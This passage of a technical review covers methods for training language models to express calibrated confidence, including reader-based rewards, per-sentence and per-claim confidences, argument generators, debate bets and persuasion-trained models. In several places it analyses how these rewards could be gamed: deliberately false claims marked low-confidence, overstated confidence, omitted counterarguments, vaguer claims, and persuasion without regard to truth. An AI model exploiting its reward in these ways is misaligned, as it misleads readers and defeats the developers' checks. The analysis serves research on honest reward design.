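*LACIE* (2024) also trains a model through a listener, but rewards it by whether the listener accepts the answer. In the simplest reward of this kind, the model earns a point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average if the listener accepts it and 0.4 if not. The model therefore does best by making the answer convincing enough to be accepted, and earns nothing extra for making it sound less certain than an answer with a 95% chance. It would also earn a full point for a deliberately wrong answer that the listener is sure to reject. Scoring the listener's whole forecast avoids both problems, but requires the listener to give a probability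 instead of a yes or no.

### Training a model to inform the reader

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They turned questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, into requests for a paragraph on each question's topic.

The model first had to learn to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, it wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2, a commercial model, merged the eight into one summary whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If most of the paragraphs gave one answer and a few gave another, the summary would assign the first a high probability and the second a low one. Band and colleagues then trained the model to write such a summary in a single attempt.

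These frequencies measure how consistently the model makes a claim, and a model can make the same mistake eight times. The next stage, reinforcement learning, therefore compares the text with the true answer.

This stage needs a reader for every text, but training ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 770,000 paragraphs, too many for people to read. Band and colleagues had a commercial language model make forecasts from sample paragraphs, then trained two smaller models to imitate it. The first lists every answer the paragraph offers to the question, and the second gives each listed answer a probability, with zero for unlisted answers.

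Because the second model judges each answer separately, the probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that made two rival answers both sound 90% likely would earn −0.11 whichever was true. A penalty removes this advantage, and a further term limits how far the model drifts from its starting point:

$$R=\log f_y-\lambda\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'}f_{y'}\Bigr|-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

The sum runs over all answers $y'$. For the two rival answers at 90% each, it is 1.8. Band and colleagues set $\lambda=5$, so the penalty is 4. They prove that any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the score strictly proper again. Multiplying all the probabilities by some $Z>1$ adds $\ln Z$ to the log score but subtracts a penalty of $\lambda(Z-1)$, which is always larger.

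In the last term, $\pi(z)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes text $z$, and $\pi_0(z)$ is the probability that the summary-trained model writes it. Without this term, the model might find phrasings that raise its reward because the imitation reader misinterprets them, but that would not inform a person. Band and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$.

The reward encourages overconfidence when the model can't name the alternatives. Suppose the model gives one answer a 70% chance and has no idea what else might be right. If the true answer is missing from the text, the reader gives it zero probability, and the log score falls to its floor of −9.2 (Band and colleagues treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001), however confident the text is in its one candidate. If the candidate is right, higher confidence always earns a higher score. The text with the best expected score therefore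 leaves the reader 100% sure of an answer to which the model gives only a 70% chance.

The published examples fit this concern. In four of them, the trained model named two or three rival answers and divided the whole 100% among them. For a question about which enzymes activate a growth pathway, it gave two wrong answers 70% and 20%, and the right one 10%. Only one example, about the novel *Treasure Island*, explicitly left 5% for "another book". Puri and colleagues also saw that models listing three answers tended to divide the whole 100% among them.

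### What the reader-based reward achieved

The table compares three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first was trained to write paragraphs containing the right answer, with no reward for expressing doubt. The second was trained only on the summaries, and the third was trained with both the summaries and the reader-based reward. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right or, for biographies, the share of claims that were true.

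| Test | Correctness only: accuracy, ECE | Summaries only: accuracy, ECE | Summaries and reader reward: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| SciQ (school science) | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
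| Biographies of 500 people | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The model trained only for correctness hardly ever expressed doubt, so readers took its answers as certain and its ECE was almost equal to its error rate. Any sensible hedging would have lowered the ECE, so the comparison with summaries alone is more informative. There, the reader-based reward improved both calibration and accuracy on every test, and people's forecasts improved about as much as the simulated reader's.

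The trained model was calibrated as well as or better than the kind of summaries it had learned from. When Claude 2 merged eight fresh paragraphs for each TriviaQA question, the ECE was 0.11, about the same as the trained model achieved with a single paragraph. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.21 for the trained model and 0.30 for the summaries. GPT-4, a much larger model, was right on 78% of a smaller TriviaQA sample, but had an ECE of 0.21 when asked to state its uncertainty as probabilities.

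Band and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence on TriviaQA. The forecasts covered a wide range, and accuracy rose with them, so readers could tell stronger answers from weaker ones.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar subjects. On the biomedical questions, the reader's confidence was off by 34 percentage points on average. It was almost certainly too high, since accuracy was only 39% and confidence could hardly have been that far below it. The model's warnings were therefore poorest on the least familiar subject, which is a serious weakness for a system that might write about any policy question.

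All the readers, human and simulated, had instructions to ignore what they already knew about the answer. This isolates what the text conveys, but people who read an argument about a congestion charge usually have views on traffic already. They may also distrust machine-written text. If readers treat every stated 90% as 75%, a text that states the model's confidence honestly will leave them underconfident. A model trained on such readers would learn to state more confidence than it had, because the reward depends on the reader's final confidence.

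Each training paragraph was also scored on only one question, which the request for the paragraph had largely revealed. The rest of the paragraph did not affect the reward. An argument generator would have less information about what readers might later ask, and would have to inform them about many points at once.

The biographies partly test this, because Band and colleagues graded every factual claim in them. Claude 2 split each text into claims, dropped the subjective ones, and checked the rest against Wikipedia passages. It also converted phrases such as "I believe" into probabilities, guided by a list from a study of how people interpret such phrases. The model under test had never trained on biographies, yet its ECE was less than half that of the correctness-only version.

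Accuracy rose too, but partly because the claims became vaguer. Band and colleagues note this about the summary-trained model, which was more accurate than the model trained for correctness even though its training had not rewarded accuracy. In their example about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the correctness-only text gives dates for his moves between teams, several of them wrong. The text from the model trained with the reader reward describes him as having worked for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren" and states with certainty that he had "a profound impact" on the sport. Another paragraph, on elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, ends by stating with certainty that a term for them exists, and sentences like these still count as true claims.

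### A confidence for every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, have the model write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with evidence about its subject and gives it a factuality score $v$ from 0 to 1. With the confidence $q$ rescaled to the same range, the core of the reward is the average over sentences of

$$v\log q+(1-v)\log(1-q)$$

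This is the log score, extended to sentences that are partly true. The best $q$ is the average factuality score the model expects. A $q$ of 0.5 may mean that the sentence has an even chance of being entirely true, or that half its contents are certainly false. A reader can't tell these cases apart because the sentence isn't split into claims.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on articles about people, places and other subjects from the WildHallucinations dataset. They tried GRPO with this reward, and also DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. Both texts in a pair contained the same sentences, but the preferred one had the fact-checker's scores as its confidences and the other had wrong scores chosen at random.

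The table gives results for texts the models wrote themselves. LUQ, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, measures how well several generated texts agree. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches that of the factuality scores, with 1 for a perfect match. ECE here is adapted to partial truth.

| Method | WildHallucinations: ECE, rank correlation | Biographies: ECE, rank correlation | PopQA: ECE, rank correlation |
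|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.215, 0.568 | 0.295, 0.638 | 0.232, 0.625 |
| Worked examples only | 0.151, 0.588 | 0.261, 0.589 | 0.278, 0.526 |
| GRPO | 0.082, 0.631 | 0.111, 0.687 | 0.051, 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.054, 0.621 | 0.061, 0.674 | 0.040, 0.626 |

Both kinds of training beat worked examples, including on biographies and PopQA topics, which the models hadn't trained on. Training improved calibration more than ranking. On WildHallucinations, GRPO nearly halved the ECE but raised the rank correlation by only 0.04.

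One case study suggests why worked examples fall short. After a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, all three models ranked 10 first. The GRPO model's next choices were 9, 8 and 7, while the model trained on worked examples ranked 0 and 1 close behind. That second model seems to have learned the numbers as separate labels rather than points on a scale.

In theory, this reward is dangerous because a model can score higher by replacing an uncertain sentence with one it knows is false and marking it 0. Zhang and colleagues' code rescales the log score, stretches it, and adds a small bonus for factual sentences. A true sentence at full confidence then earns 33.1, and a false one at zero confidence earns 31.6. A sentence with an even chance of being true, honestly marked 5, earns only 27.7 on average.

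Zhang and colleagues report no such effect. Factual accuracy and length did not decline, and they found no repetition loops or collapse into templates when they inspected 100 texts from each method. As in Tan and colleagues' experiments on single answers, training with an exploitable reward didn't always lead the model to exploit it. The model may seldom have produced deliberate falsehoods during training because it started from ordinary articles, but a longer or less restricted run could turn out differently.

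The fact-checking was automatic throughout. During GRPO training, a frozen copy of the model checked claims against supplied evidence. For evaluation, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared its scores with those of two people on 312 sentences. The rank correlation between GPT-4o and the average of the two people was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people. This agreement makes large-scale checking realistic for articles on subjects with a Wikipedia page or good search results, but there is no such page for checking a claim that a charge will cut traffic.

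### Splitting the text into claims

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, assigns confidence to units smaller than a sentence. The model reasons about a question and then lists separate claims, each with its own confidence. Liu and Wang trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in three stages.

The first stage trained the model to produce claims that a checker can use. The model learned the format from about 3,000 examples. To prepare these examples, an automatic checker compared their claims with evidence from a search, and another model corrected the confidences to match. Training with GRPO then rewarded claims that were relevant to the question, could be verified on their own, and matched the model's reasoning.

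Splitting a text into claims can easily remove the context needed to check them. When asked to continue the series "hydrogen, lithium, boron", one early model claimed with 99% confidence that "the series" starts with the first three elements of the periodic table. The claim is false for this series, but a checker can't evaluate it without seeing which series it refers to.

The second stage trains the confidences. The model writes four texts for each prompt, and Liu and Wang select the one with the worst Brier score. Another language model raises the confidence stated for the text's true claims and lowers it for the false ones, leaving the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version.

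The third stage trains factual accuracy with GRPO. Each true claim earns 0.4 and each false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This reward trains only the words of the claims, not their confidences. In use, the model drops claims with a confidence below 80% and turns the rest into a finished text that shows their confidences.

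CURE raised claim-level accuracy on all three main tests. It reached 84.4% on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke errors, and 90.2% on LongFact, whose questions require detailed factual answers. A competing method that trained only for factual quality reached 77.1% and 79.4% on those two tests. On biographies, CURE reached 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the competing method and 45.7% for the untrained model.

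On biographies, though, CURE was worse than the untrained model on every measure of confidence. Its ECE was 0.189 against 0.124, its Brier score 0.268 against 0.239, and its AUROC 0.676 against 0.691. The untrained model's confidences came from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good scores to low accuracy combined with uniformly low confidence. That could explain the ECE and the Brier score, but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences.

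Dropping doubtful claims can also reward vagueness. One example used to teach the model its format is about a labour protest in Chicago in 1886. It gives 40% to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 95% to the claim that they killed "several". A cut-off of 80% keeps only the vaguer claim. That is reasonable when sources disagree about the number, but a model can raise its accuracy on almost any subject by making vaguer claims. Liu and Wang checked coverage against lists of reference facts and found that it stayed competitive with the untrained model's.

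### Why a joint reward left confidence too high

Liu and Wang separated the stages because training on correctness and the Brier score together had failed. Their joint reward for a text was the sum over its claims of

$$a+1-(q-a)^2-\epsilon$$

where $q$ and $a$ are the stated confidence and the outcome, as before, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed charge per claim. After this training, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 90%.

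The uniformly high confidence is surprising, because honest confidence maximises the combined reward here, as it does for single answers. Each confidence affects only its own claim's Brier term, so for any list of claims the honest confidences earn the most. The uniformly high confidence must therefore be a failure of training.

The next table gives results on FactBench. All runs start from the model in the first row, and the group size is the number of texts that GRPO compares for each prompt.

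| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, groups of 4 | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, groups of 8 | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint reward, groups of 16 | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, groups of 16, reweighted Brier | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Confidence only, GRPO, reweighted Brier | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
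| Confidence only, DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Full CURE | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The full method has the best AUROC, but three of the four joint runs have a better Brier score. DPO alone improved the AUROC but worsened the Brier score. Liu and Wang put most weight on AUROC because a model can get a good ECE or Brier score by stating its average accuracy for every claim. None of these models did even that well. A model that was right on 84% of its claims and stated 84% for each would have a Brier score of about 0.13, assuming the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims. A user who sets a cut-off by trial and error needs good ranking, while a reader who takes the stated percentages at face value also needs them to be accurate.

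One of Liu and Wang's two explanations for the failure of the joint reward is that true claims come to outnumber false ones during training, which pushes confidence up. This explains a rise to the average accuracy, but not beyond it, because if 84% of claims are true, the Brier score favours an average confidence of 84%.

Their other explanation is that the texts GRPO compares for one prompt contain different claims, so the comparison mostly reflects which text had more true claims rather than which had better confidences.

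A rough calculation supports part of this. Take a text with twenty independent claims, each with an 84% chance of being true and a stated confidence of 95%. Turning one false claim into a true one raises the joint reward by 1.9. The number of true claims has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the reward has a standard deviation of about 3.1. If one claim has only an even chance of being true and the model lowers its confidence in that claim to 50%, the reward rises by 0.2 on average, about a fifteenth of the standard deviation. For a single answer with the same even chance, the same correction would raise the reward by about a fifth of the standard deviation. It would therefore be much harder for the model to learn which claims in the long text deserve less confidence.

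General overconfidence should be easier to correct in a long text than in a single answer. Lowering all twenty confidences from 95% to 84% improves the total score by 0.24 on average, which is 8% of the random variation, compared with under 2% for a single answer. Differences in content can explain why joint training barely improved the AUROC, but not why nearly all the confidences stayed above 90%.

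The design of the reward may explain some of the rest. A claim with a chance $p$ of being true, stated with confidence $p$, adds $1+p^2-\epsilon$ to the reward on average. With the penalty $\epsilon=0.6$ that Liu and Wang use in their main experiments, even a claim that is certainly false adds 0.4 if its stated confidence is 0%, and a claim with an 84% chance of being true adds 1.1. Correcting the confidence in that second claim from 95% to 84% adds only 0.012. Adding another such claim therefore raises the reward as much as correcting about ninety confidences, so differences in length between texts would hide the calibration signal even further. Averaging the reward over claims, as Zhang and colleagues do over sentences, would remove this effect.

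Liu and Wang gave false claims more weight in the Brier score to offset their rarity, so the score is no longer proper. If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, which their formula approaches for small batches, the expected reward for a claim with an 84% chance of being true is highest at a stated confidence of 50%. A model that learned to maximize this reward would have become badly underconfident. The ECE fell only from 0.154 to 0.143, so the model seems to have learned very little from the Brier term, however it was weighted.

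Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against blaming GRPO itself. Their GRPO also compared whole texts with different content, and the ECE still fell by almost half. When they gave the trained model fixed texts to mark, so that content couldn't affect the comparison, the ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.152 before GRPO. Their reward depended mostly on confidence, because the bonus for factual sentences was at most 1.5 points out of 33. Liu and Wang gave correctness one point per claim, equal to the whole range of the Brier term.

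The log score also penalises overconfidence more steeply. If a claim has an 84% chance of being true, stating 99% raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.02 and the expected log penalty by 0.31. The log score varies about five times as much from text to text as the Brier score, but its signal is still roughly three times as clear. Zhang and colleagues also tried linear and quadratic rewards and found the logarithmic one more effective.

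Training length may also matter. In Zhang and colleagues' run, the ECE on fixed texts was still 0.094 after 1,500 steps and took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.025. Liu and Wang made one pass through 4,000 prompts with 16 texts for each prompt, or 64,000 texts in total. Damani and colleagues used ten times as many responses to train confidence in single answers.

DPO avoids the problem of differing content because both texts in a pair make the same claims. But the corrected confidences are set after the claims have been checked. If claims of some kind are true 60% of the time, a model that copied these confidences would call six in ten of them nearly certain and the other four almost certainly false, instead of stating 60% for each. This may be why DPO worsened the Brier score in Liu and Wang's experiment, although Zhang and colleagues also took their preferred confidences from a fact-checker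 and got well-calibrated results.

A developer could keep the content fixed and still use a proper score. The model would write one text, then propose sixteen sets of confidences for its claims, and GRPO would compare only those sets. All the sets would cover the same true and false claims, so a lucky choice of content couldn't affect the comparison. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a similar method for single answers, fixing the answer and training only the confidence.

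## Experiments in which the text is an argument

The models in those experiments wrote biographies and factual answers, which don't defend a conclusion. Only a few experiments use argumentative texts. The one closest to the proposal rewards an argument generator when its arguments lead to the right verdict on a disputed claim.

### A generator rewarded for the right verdict

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes a system called ITA (inference-time argumentation), built mainly on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. One model, the generator, writes short arguments for and against a claim, ideally one sentence each. A second model, the scorer, rates the strength of each argument between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines these ratings into a strength for the claim, and two thresholds turn that strength into a verdict of true, false or uncertain.

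Write $s_i$ for the ratings of the supporting arguments and $t_j$ for those of the attacking ones. Each side's combined force is

$$S=1-\prod_i(1-s_i),\qquad T=1-\prod_j(1-t_j)$$

with a force of zero for a side that has no arguments. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so its final strength is

$$v=0.5+0.5\,(S-T)$$

The verdict is "true" if $v$ is at least 2/3, "false" if it is at most 1/3, and "uncertain" in between.

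Suppose the claim is that a congestion charge reduced traffic. The generator writes two supporting arguments, rated 0.8 and 0.5, and one attacking argument, rated 0.6. Then $S=1-0.2\times0.5=0.9$ and $T=0.6$, so $v=0.65$ and the verdict is "uncertain". A third supporting argument rated 0.5 would raise $v$ to 0.675 and change the verdict to "true".

The generator learns by GRPO. Its reward depends on the strength and on the claim's correct label, which comes from an existing dataset. With these thresholds, the formulas simplify to

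$$R_{\text{true}}=\min(100,\;300v-100)$$
$$R_{\text{false}}=\min(100,\;200-300v)$$
$$R_{\text{uncertain}}=\min(100,\;600v-100,\;500-600v)$$

At a strength of 0.65, the generator earns 95 if the label is "true", 5 if it is "false" and 100 if it is "uncertain".

This reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true and is otherwise false, a strength of 0.6 earns 80 when it is true and 20 when it is false, for an average of 56. A strength of 2/3 earns 100 or 0, for an average of 60, so overstating raises the expected reward. The best strength is 2/3 for any chance of truth between 50% and 100%. The reward has the same flaw as the plain distance $|q-a|$, except that the caps stop the exaggeration at the threshold instead of at certainty.

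ITA is meant to produce correct verdicts, and its strengths aren't presented as probabilities, so this is a flaw only if someone wants to read them as probabilities. The scorer's training is closer to the proposal, because its loss is the squared difference between the strength and the label, with "true" coded as 1, "uncertain" as 0.5 and "false" as 0. For claims labelled true or false, this is the Brier score.

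Giving the generator the same squared-error reward would make the reward proper, but probably wouldn't be enough. The researchers sampled only two texts per claim, and GRPO scales rewards by the group's spread, so the better text always gets the same positive advantage, however small its lead. If similar claims are true 60% of the time, the text with the higher strength wins 60% of the comparisons, so training keeps pushing the strength up even after it passes 0.6.

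### Bad arguments for the right verdict

ITA's reward is based on the verdict, not on the arguments behind it. A false argument for a true claim raises the reward as much as a sound one if the scorer rates the two equally. The system doesn't look up evidence, and the paper warns that its arguments may be plausible but factually unsupported.

The formula also gives the generator a reason to leave out opposing arguments. Two attacking arguments rated 0.5 have a combined force of 0.75, which limits the claim's strength to 0.625 however many supporting arguments there are. A generator that assigns the claim a high probability can therefore score better by omitting one of the attacks, like the advocate who reported only the successful cities.

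The final label also doesn't determine what each argument's rating should be. For example, a supporting argument rated 0.9 and an attacking argument rated 0.3 give a strength of 0.8, and so does a single supporting argument rated 0.6. One test of the ratings used sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. Before training, the rank correlation between the ratings and that order was 0.88. After training on verdicts, it fell to 0.71 for one scorer and 0.53 for another, possibly in part because of noise in the machine-made data. Training on both verdicts and ranked examples raised it above 0.9. Scoring only the conclusion therefore probably won't give a developer meaningful confidence ratings for each premise.

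### How well the system worked

The researchers trained on 1,000 claims, split almost evenly among the three labels. They tested on a balanced mix of 750 claims and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The uncertain claims in the mixed set came from debate topics, such as whether robots in manufacturing lead to better products. The researchers removed statements of opinion such as "We should ban lotteries", so the experiment doesn't cover the kind of conclusion found in most policy arguments.

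The table gives accuracy on the mixed set and, for AVeriTeC, balanced accuracy, which weights the three labels equally. Guessing would score about 33% on both. The trained scorer is the version that did best on separate validation claims.

| System | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct verdict, trained on labelled examples | 65.9% | 44.6% |
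| Direct verdict, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, no training | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained generator only | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Arguments, trained scorer only | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the generator added 0.6 points on one set and 2.0 on the other, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. Training the scorer added 9.2 and 5.4 points. Training both was no better than training the scorer alone. The paper suggests that the scorer may have been a poor match for the trained generator's arguments because it was trained on different ones.

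The scorer's gain also depended on its training and on the formula for combining the ratings. Adding the ranking and consistency exercises to the training cut accuracy on the mixed claims from 67.7% to 58.4%, but with a different formula, adding them made almost no difference. Results on the mixed claims may also overstate the scorer's ability, because the uncertain claims came from a different source than the true and false ones, and a model can learn to recognise the style of a debate topic.

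These are all measures of accuracy, so they don't show whether the strengths are calibrated. The experiment does show that a reward based on truth can train a system that argues, but most of the benefit went to the model that rates the arguments and hardly any to the one that writes them.

### Debaters who bet on winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured confidence during arguments without training any models. Ten language models debated six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model that gave it stated its chance of winning as a private bet from 0 to 100.

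The experiment had four versions, each with 60 debates. In one, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. In one of these three, the prompt also gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%. In another, both sides could see the bets.

| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates ending with both sides at 75% or more |
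|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, bets visible | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets should average 50%, although a strong model facing a weak one could reasonably bet 73%. A higher average shows overconfidence without anyone having to decide who won. If both sides bet 83%, the winner's Brier score is 0.03 and the loser's is 0.69. The average is 0.36 whichever side wins, compared with 0.25 if both bet 50%.

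The rise in average confidence from round to round is a separate error. One debater can have good reason to grow more confident, but then its opponent should grow less confident, so the average shouldn't move. Telling the models that their chance was 50% corrected the opening average but didn't prevent the rise. Opening confidence also still varied by model, with OpenAI's o3-mini at 50% every time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 36%, and GPT-4o-mini averaging 57%.

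When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about why the opponent might win, the models' confidence rose by only 3 points over the debate, compared with about 11 for copies debating without that instruction. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current models.

### Confidence in winning and confidence in a claim

A debater's chance of winning can be very different from the chance that its claim is true. Suppose a debater has to argue that a congestion charge ended asthma in a city, and the judge is easily impressed. The debater could honestly report a 1% chance that the claim is true and a 70% chance of winning.

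Scoring the debater's bet on whether it will win would teach it to predict the judge. If the developer also gives one point for a win, the reward becomes the combined correctness and Brier reward, with winning in place of being right. The model would learn to argue as persuasively as it can and to estimate accurately how persuasive it has been, whether or not its claim is true.

Scoring confidence in the claim would teach the debater to state 1%. If the judge could see that number, the debater would probably lose, so a reward for winning would push the debater to state a higher number. Keeping the number private would remove that pressure, but then the reader wouldn't benefit from the number.

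Some argument systems blur the distinction between truth and persuasiveness in their prompts. *MArgE* (2025), which checks claims by combining arguments from several language models, uses a truthfulness label for the claim and a "certainty" label for how persuasive each argument is. A writer trained to match the certainty labels would learn to predict persuasiveness, even though readers would probably take "almost certain" to be about truth.

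Bets on winning are practical because they resolve as soon as a judge decides, even on claims with no factual outcome, such as "the council should adopt the charge". But the outcome is only as reliable as the judge. Prasad and Nguyen used six AI judges, which often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, so a model trained on those verdicts would learn to bet on the opposition.

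Models can learn to predict their own success when success is objective. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model does household tasks in a text-based world and states its chance of eventual success. On a scale where stating the same confidence every time scores 0.5, the model scored 0.50 before training, about 0.56 after training on the task reward alone, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when the reward included a Brier term. This suggests that debaters could also learn to make good bets if the judges are reliable.

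Debate researchers usually use questions with known answers so they can compare the judge's verdict with the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the debaters' reward comes from a fixed judge's verdict, with penalties for bad formatting and excess length. An answer checker measures whether the judge's verdicts become less accurate during training. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also measures a debater's win rate separately from the judge's accuracy. In both papers, the truth affects the debaters' rewards only when the judge recognises it, and debaters are not rewarded for stating their confidence honestly.

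Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming and logic problems. Debate helped the judge only when the critic, the model that challenges the proposed answer, was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was on its own. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check, which would include most policy arguments.

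### Generators built to persuade

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, train a model purely to persuade a listener. The persuader has 3 billion parameters, and the listener in training is a model with 7 billion. Before each turn, the persuader receives three likely objections and an estimate of how strongly the listener holds each one. After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim. Han and colleagues combine the two ratings into an agreement score between 0 and 1.

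If the score moves from $b$ to $b'$, the main reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b'-b}{1-b} & \text{if } b'\ge b\\[2ex]\dfrac{b'-b}{b} & \text{if } b'<b\end{cases}$$

Moving the listener from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, and moving it from 0.75 to 1 earns the maximum of 1. Smaller terms cover formatting, repetition and length. No part of the reward depends on whether the claim is true, whereas Band and colleagues' reader-based reward rises only when the reader gives the true answer a higher probability. The prompt prohibits the persuader from using unverified information, but the reward does not penalize its use.

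Training improved the persuader most against the listener it trained with. With Qwen2.5 as the persuader, training raised the average shift in that listener's agreement from 8.4 to 19.2 percentage points. Against Phi-4, a listener it hadn't trained with, the average shift was 21.5 points before training and 22.0 after. Han and colleagues also had people read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final attitude. The readers' answers matched the listener's own report 78% of the time. This supports using the listener's ratings, but it doesn't test whether the arguments would persuade people.

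*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) combines existing models, without training them, into a system that writes persuasive text. The system describes the audience's beliefs and emotional triggers, plans the argument, searches the web for evidence, and writes a draft. An evaluator model then rates the draft on several qualities, including persuasiveness and factual accuracy, and the system revises the draft to improve the weakest ones.

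Hu's results suggest that accuracy had little influence on which argument won, even though truth plays a part through the web search and the accuracy rating. Another model, GPT-5.4, compared ARGUS with four simpler methods and rated each argument's accuracy from 0 to 5. In one of the nine comparisons, a method that just critiques and revises its own draft had the highest accuracy rating, 4.08 against 4.03 for ARGUS, but it won 10% of its pairings while ARGUS won 58%.

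Hu also had GPT-5.4 play a sceptical reader and rate how far each argument had changed that reader's mind, and had three people rank the arguments on 30 topics. Their instructions mentioned structure, persuasiveness and rhetorical technique, but not truth. ARGUS came first on both tests, though the people's rankings agreed only weakly.

ARGUS has to defend whichever side it is assigned. Hu reports that it fails most clearly when that side contradicts the empirical consensus, because revision can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. The system doesn't state a confidence for its claims, so it has no direct way to show readers that its case is weak.

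### What has been tested on arguments

No published study seems to have trained a model by applying a proper scoring rule to the claims in its own free-form arguments. The table shows how far researchers have tested each part of that idea, on arguments and on other kinds of text.

| Part of the proposal | On arguments | On other text |
|---|---|---|
| Reward based on known truth | ITA, using the label of the disputed claim | Many experiments, including those of Damani and colleagues |
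| Proper score on stated confidence | Only a related loss, in training ITA's scorer | Short answers, and articles in Zhang and colleagues' work |
| Separate confidence for each claim in a long text | Not tested | Factual answers and biographies, by Liu and Wang |
| Reward based on a reader's forecast | Not tested | Paragraphs answering factual questions, by Band and colleagues |
| Confidence in the writer's own success | Measured in debates by Prasad and Nguyen, but not trained | Trained on household tasks |

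The results on factual prose may not carry over to arguments, because an argument writer often has a side to defend. Liu and Wang's factual-accuracy reward favours only claims with more than a 60% chance of being true, and a writer assigned the weaker side of a question may have few relevant claims that likely. It would score best by writing a short argument, or by filling the space with true claims that hardly help its case. A proper score on stated confidence would let the writer keep its doubtful claims and label them as such, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model would do that while also being rewarded for persuading the reader.

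## Outcomes that arrive later: training on forecasts of real events

In the experiments so far, researchers could check a claim soon after the model wrote it. Arguments about policy depend heavily on forecasts, which take longer to resolve. Several teams have trained models on forecasts of real events. Their models state only probabilities, without arguments, but the researchers must also wait for outcomes.

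### What the wait does to a reward

If the reward for a text arrives a year late, the developer has probably updated the model many times, and the current version may no longer write anything similar. GRPO can correct for small differences by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. If the text was well rewarded, the algorithm ignores any token whose ratio exceeds a limit, often 1.2. After a year of other training, many ratios would be far from 1, and the old text would give a weak or erratic signal. The developer could put the old question to the current model instead, but its training data may include the outcome.

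Outcomes are also scarce. A city introduces a congestion charge once, so 32 forecasts of its effect on traffic share one outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of American presidential elections, which happen only every four years and differ each time.

A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If an event had a 70% chance and didn't happen, the correct forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.49, while a badly mistaken forecast of 10% gets a better score of 0.01.

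### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose that claims of some kind are true 70% of the time, and the writer states 80% for each. Compared with an honest 70%, the Brier score is 0.05 better for each true claim and 0.15 worse for each false one. The average loss from overstating is

$$0.3\times0.15-0.7\times0.05=0.01$$

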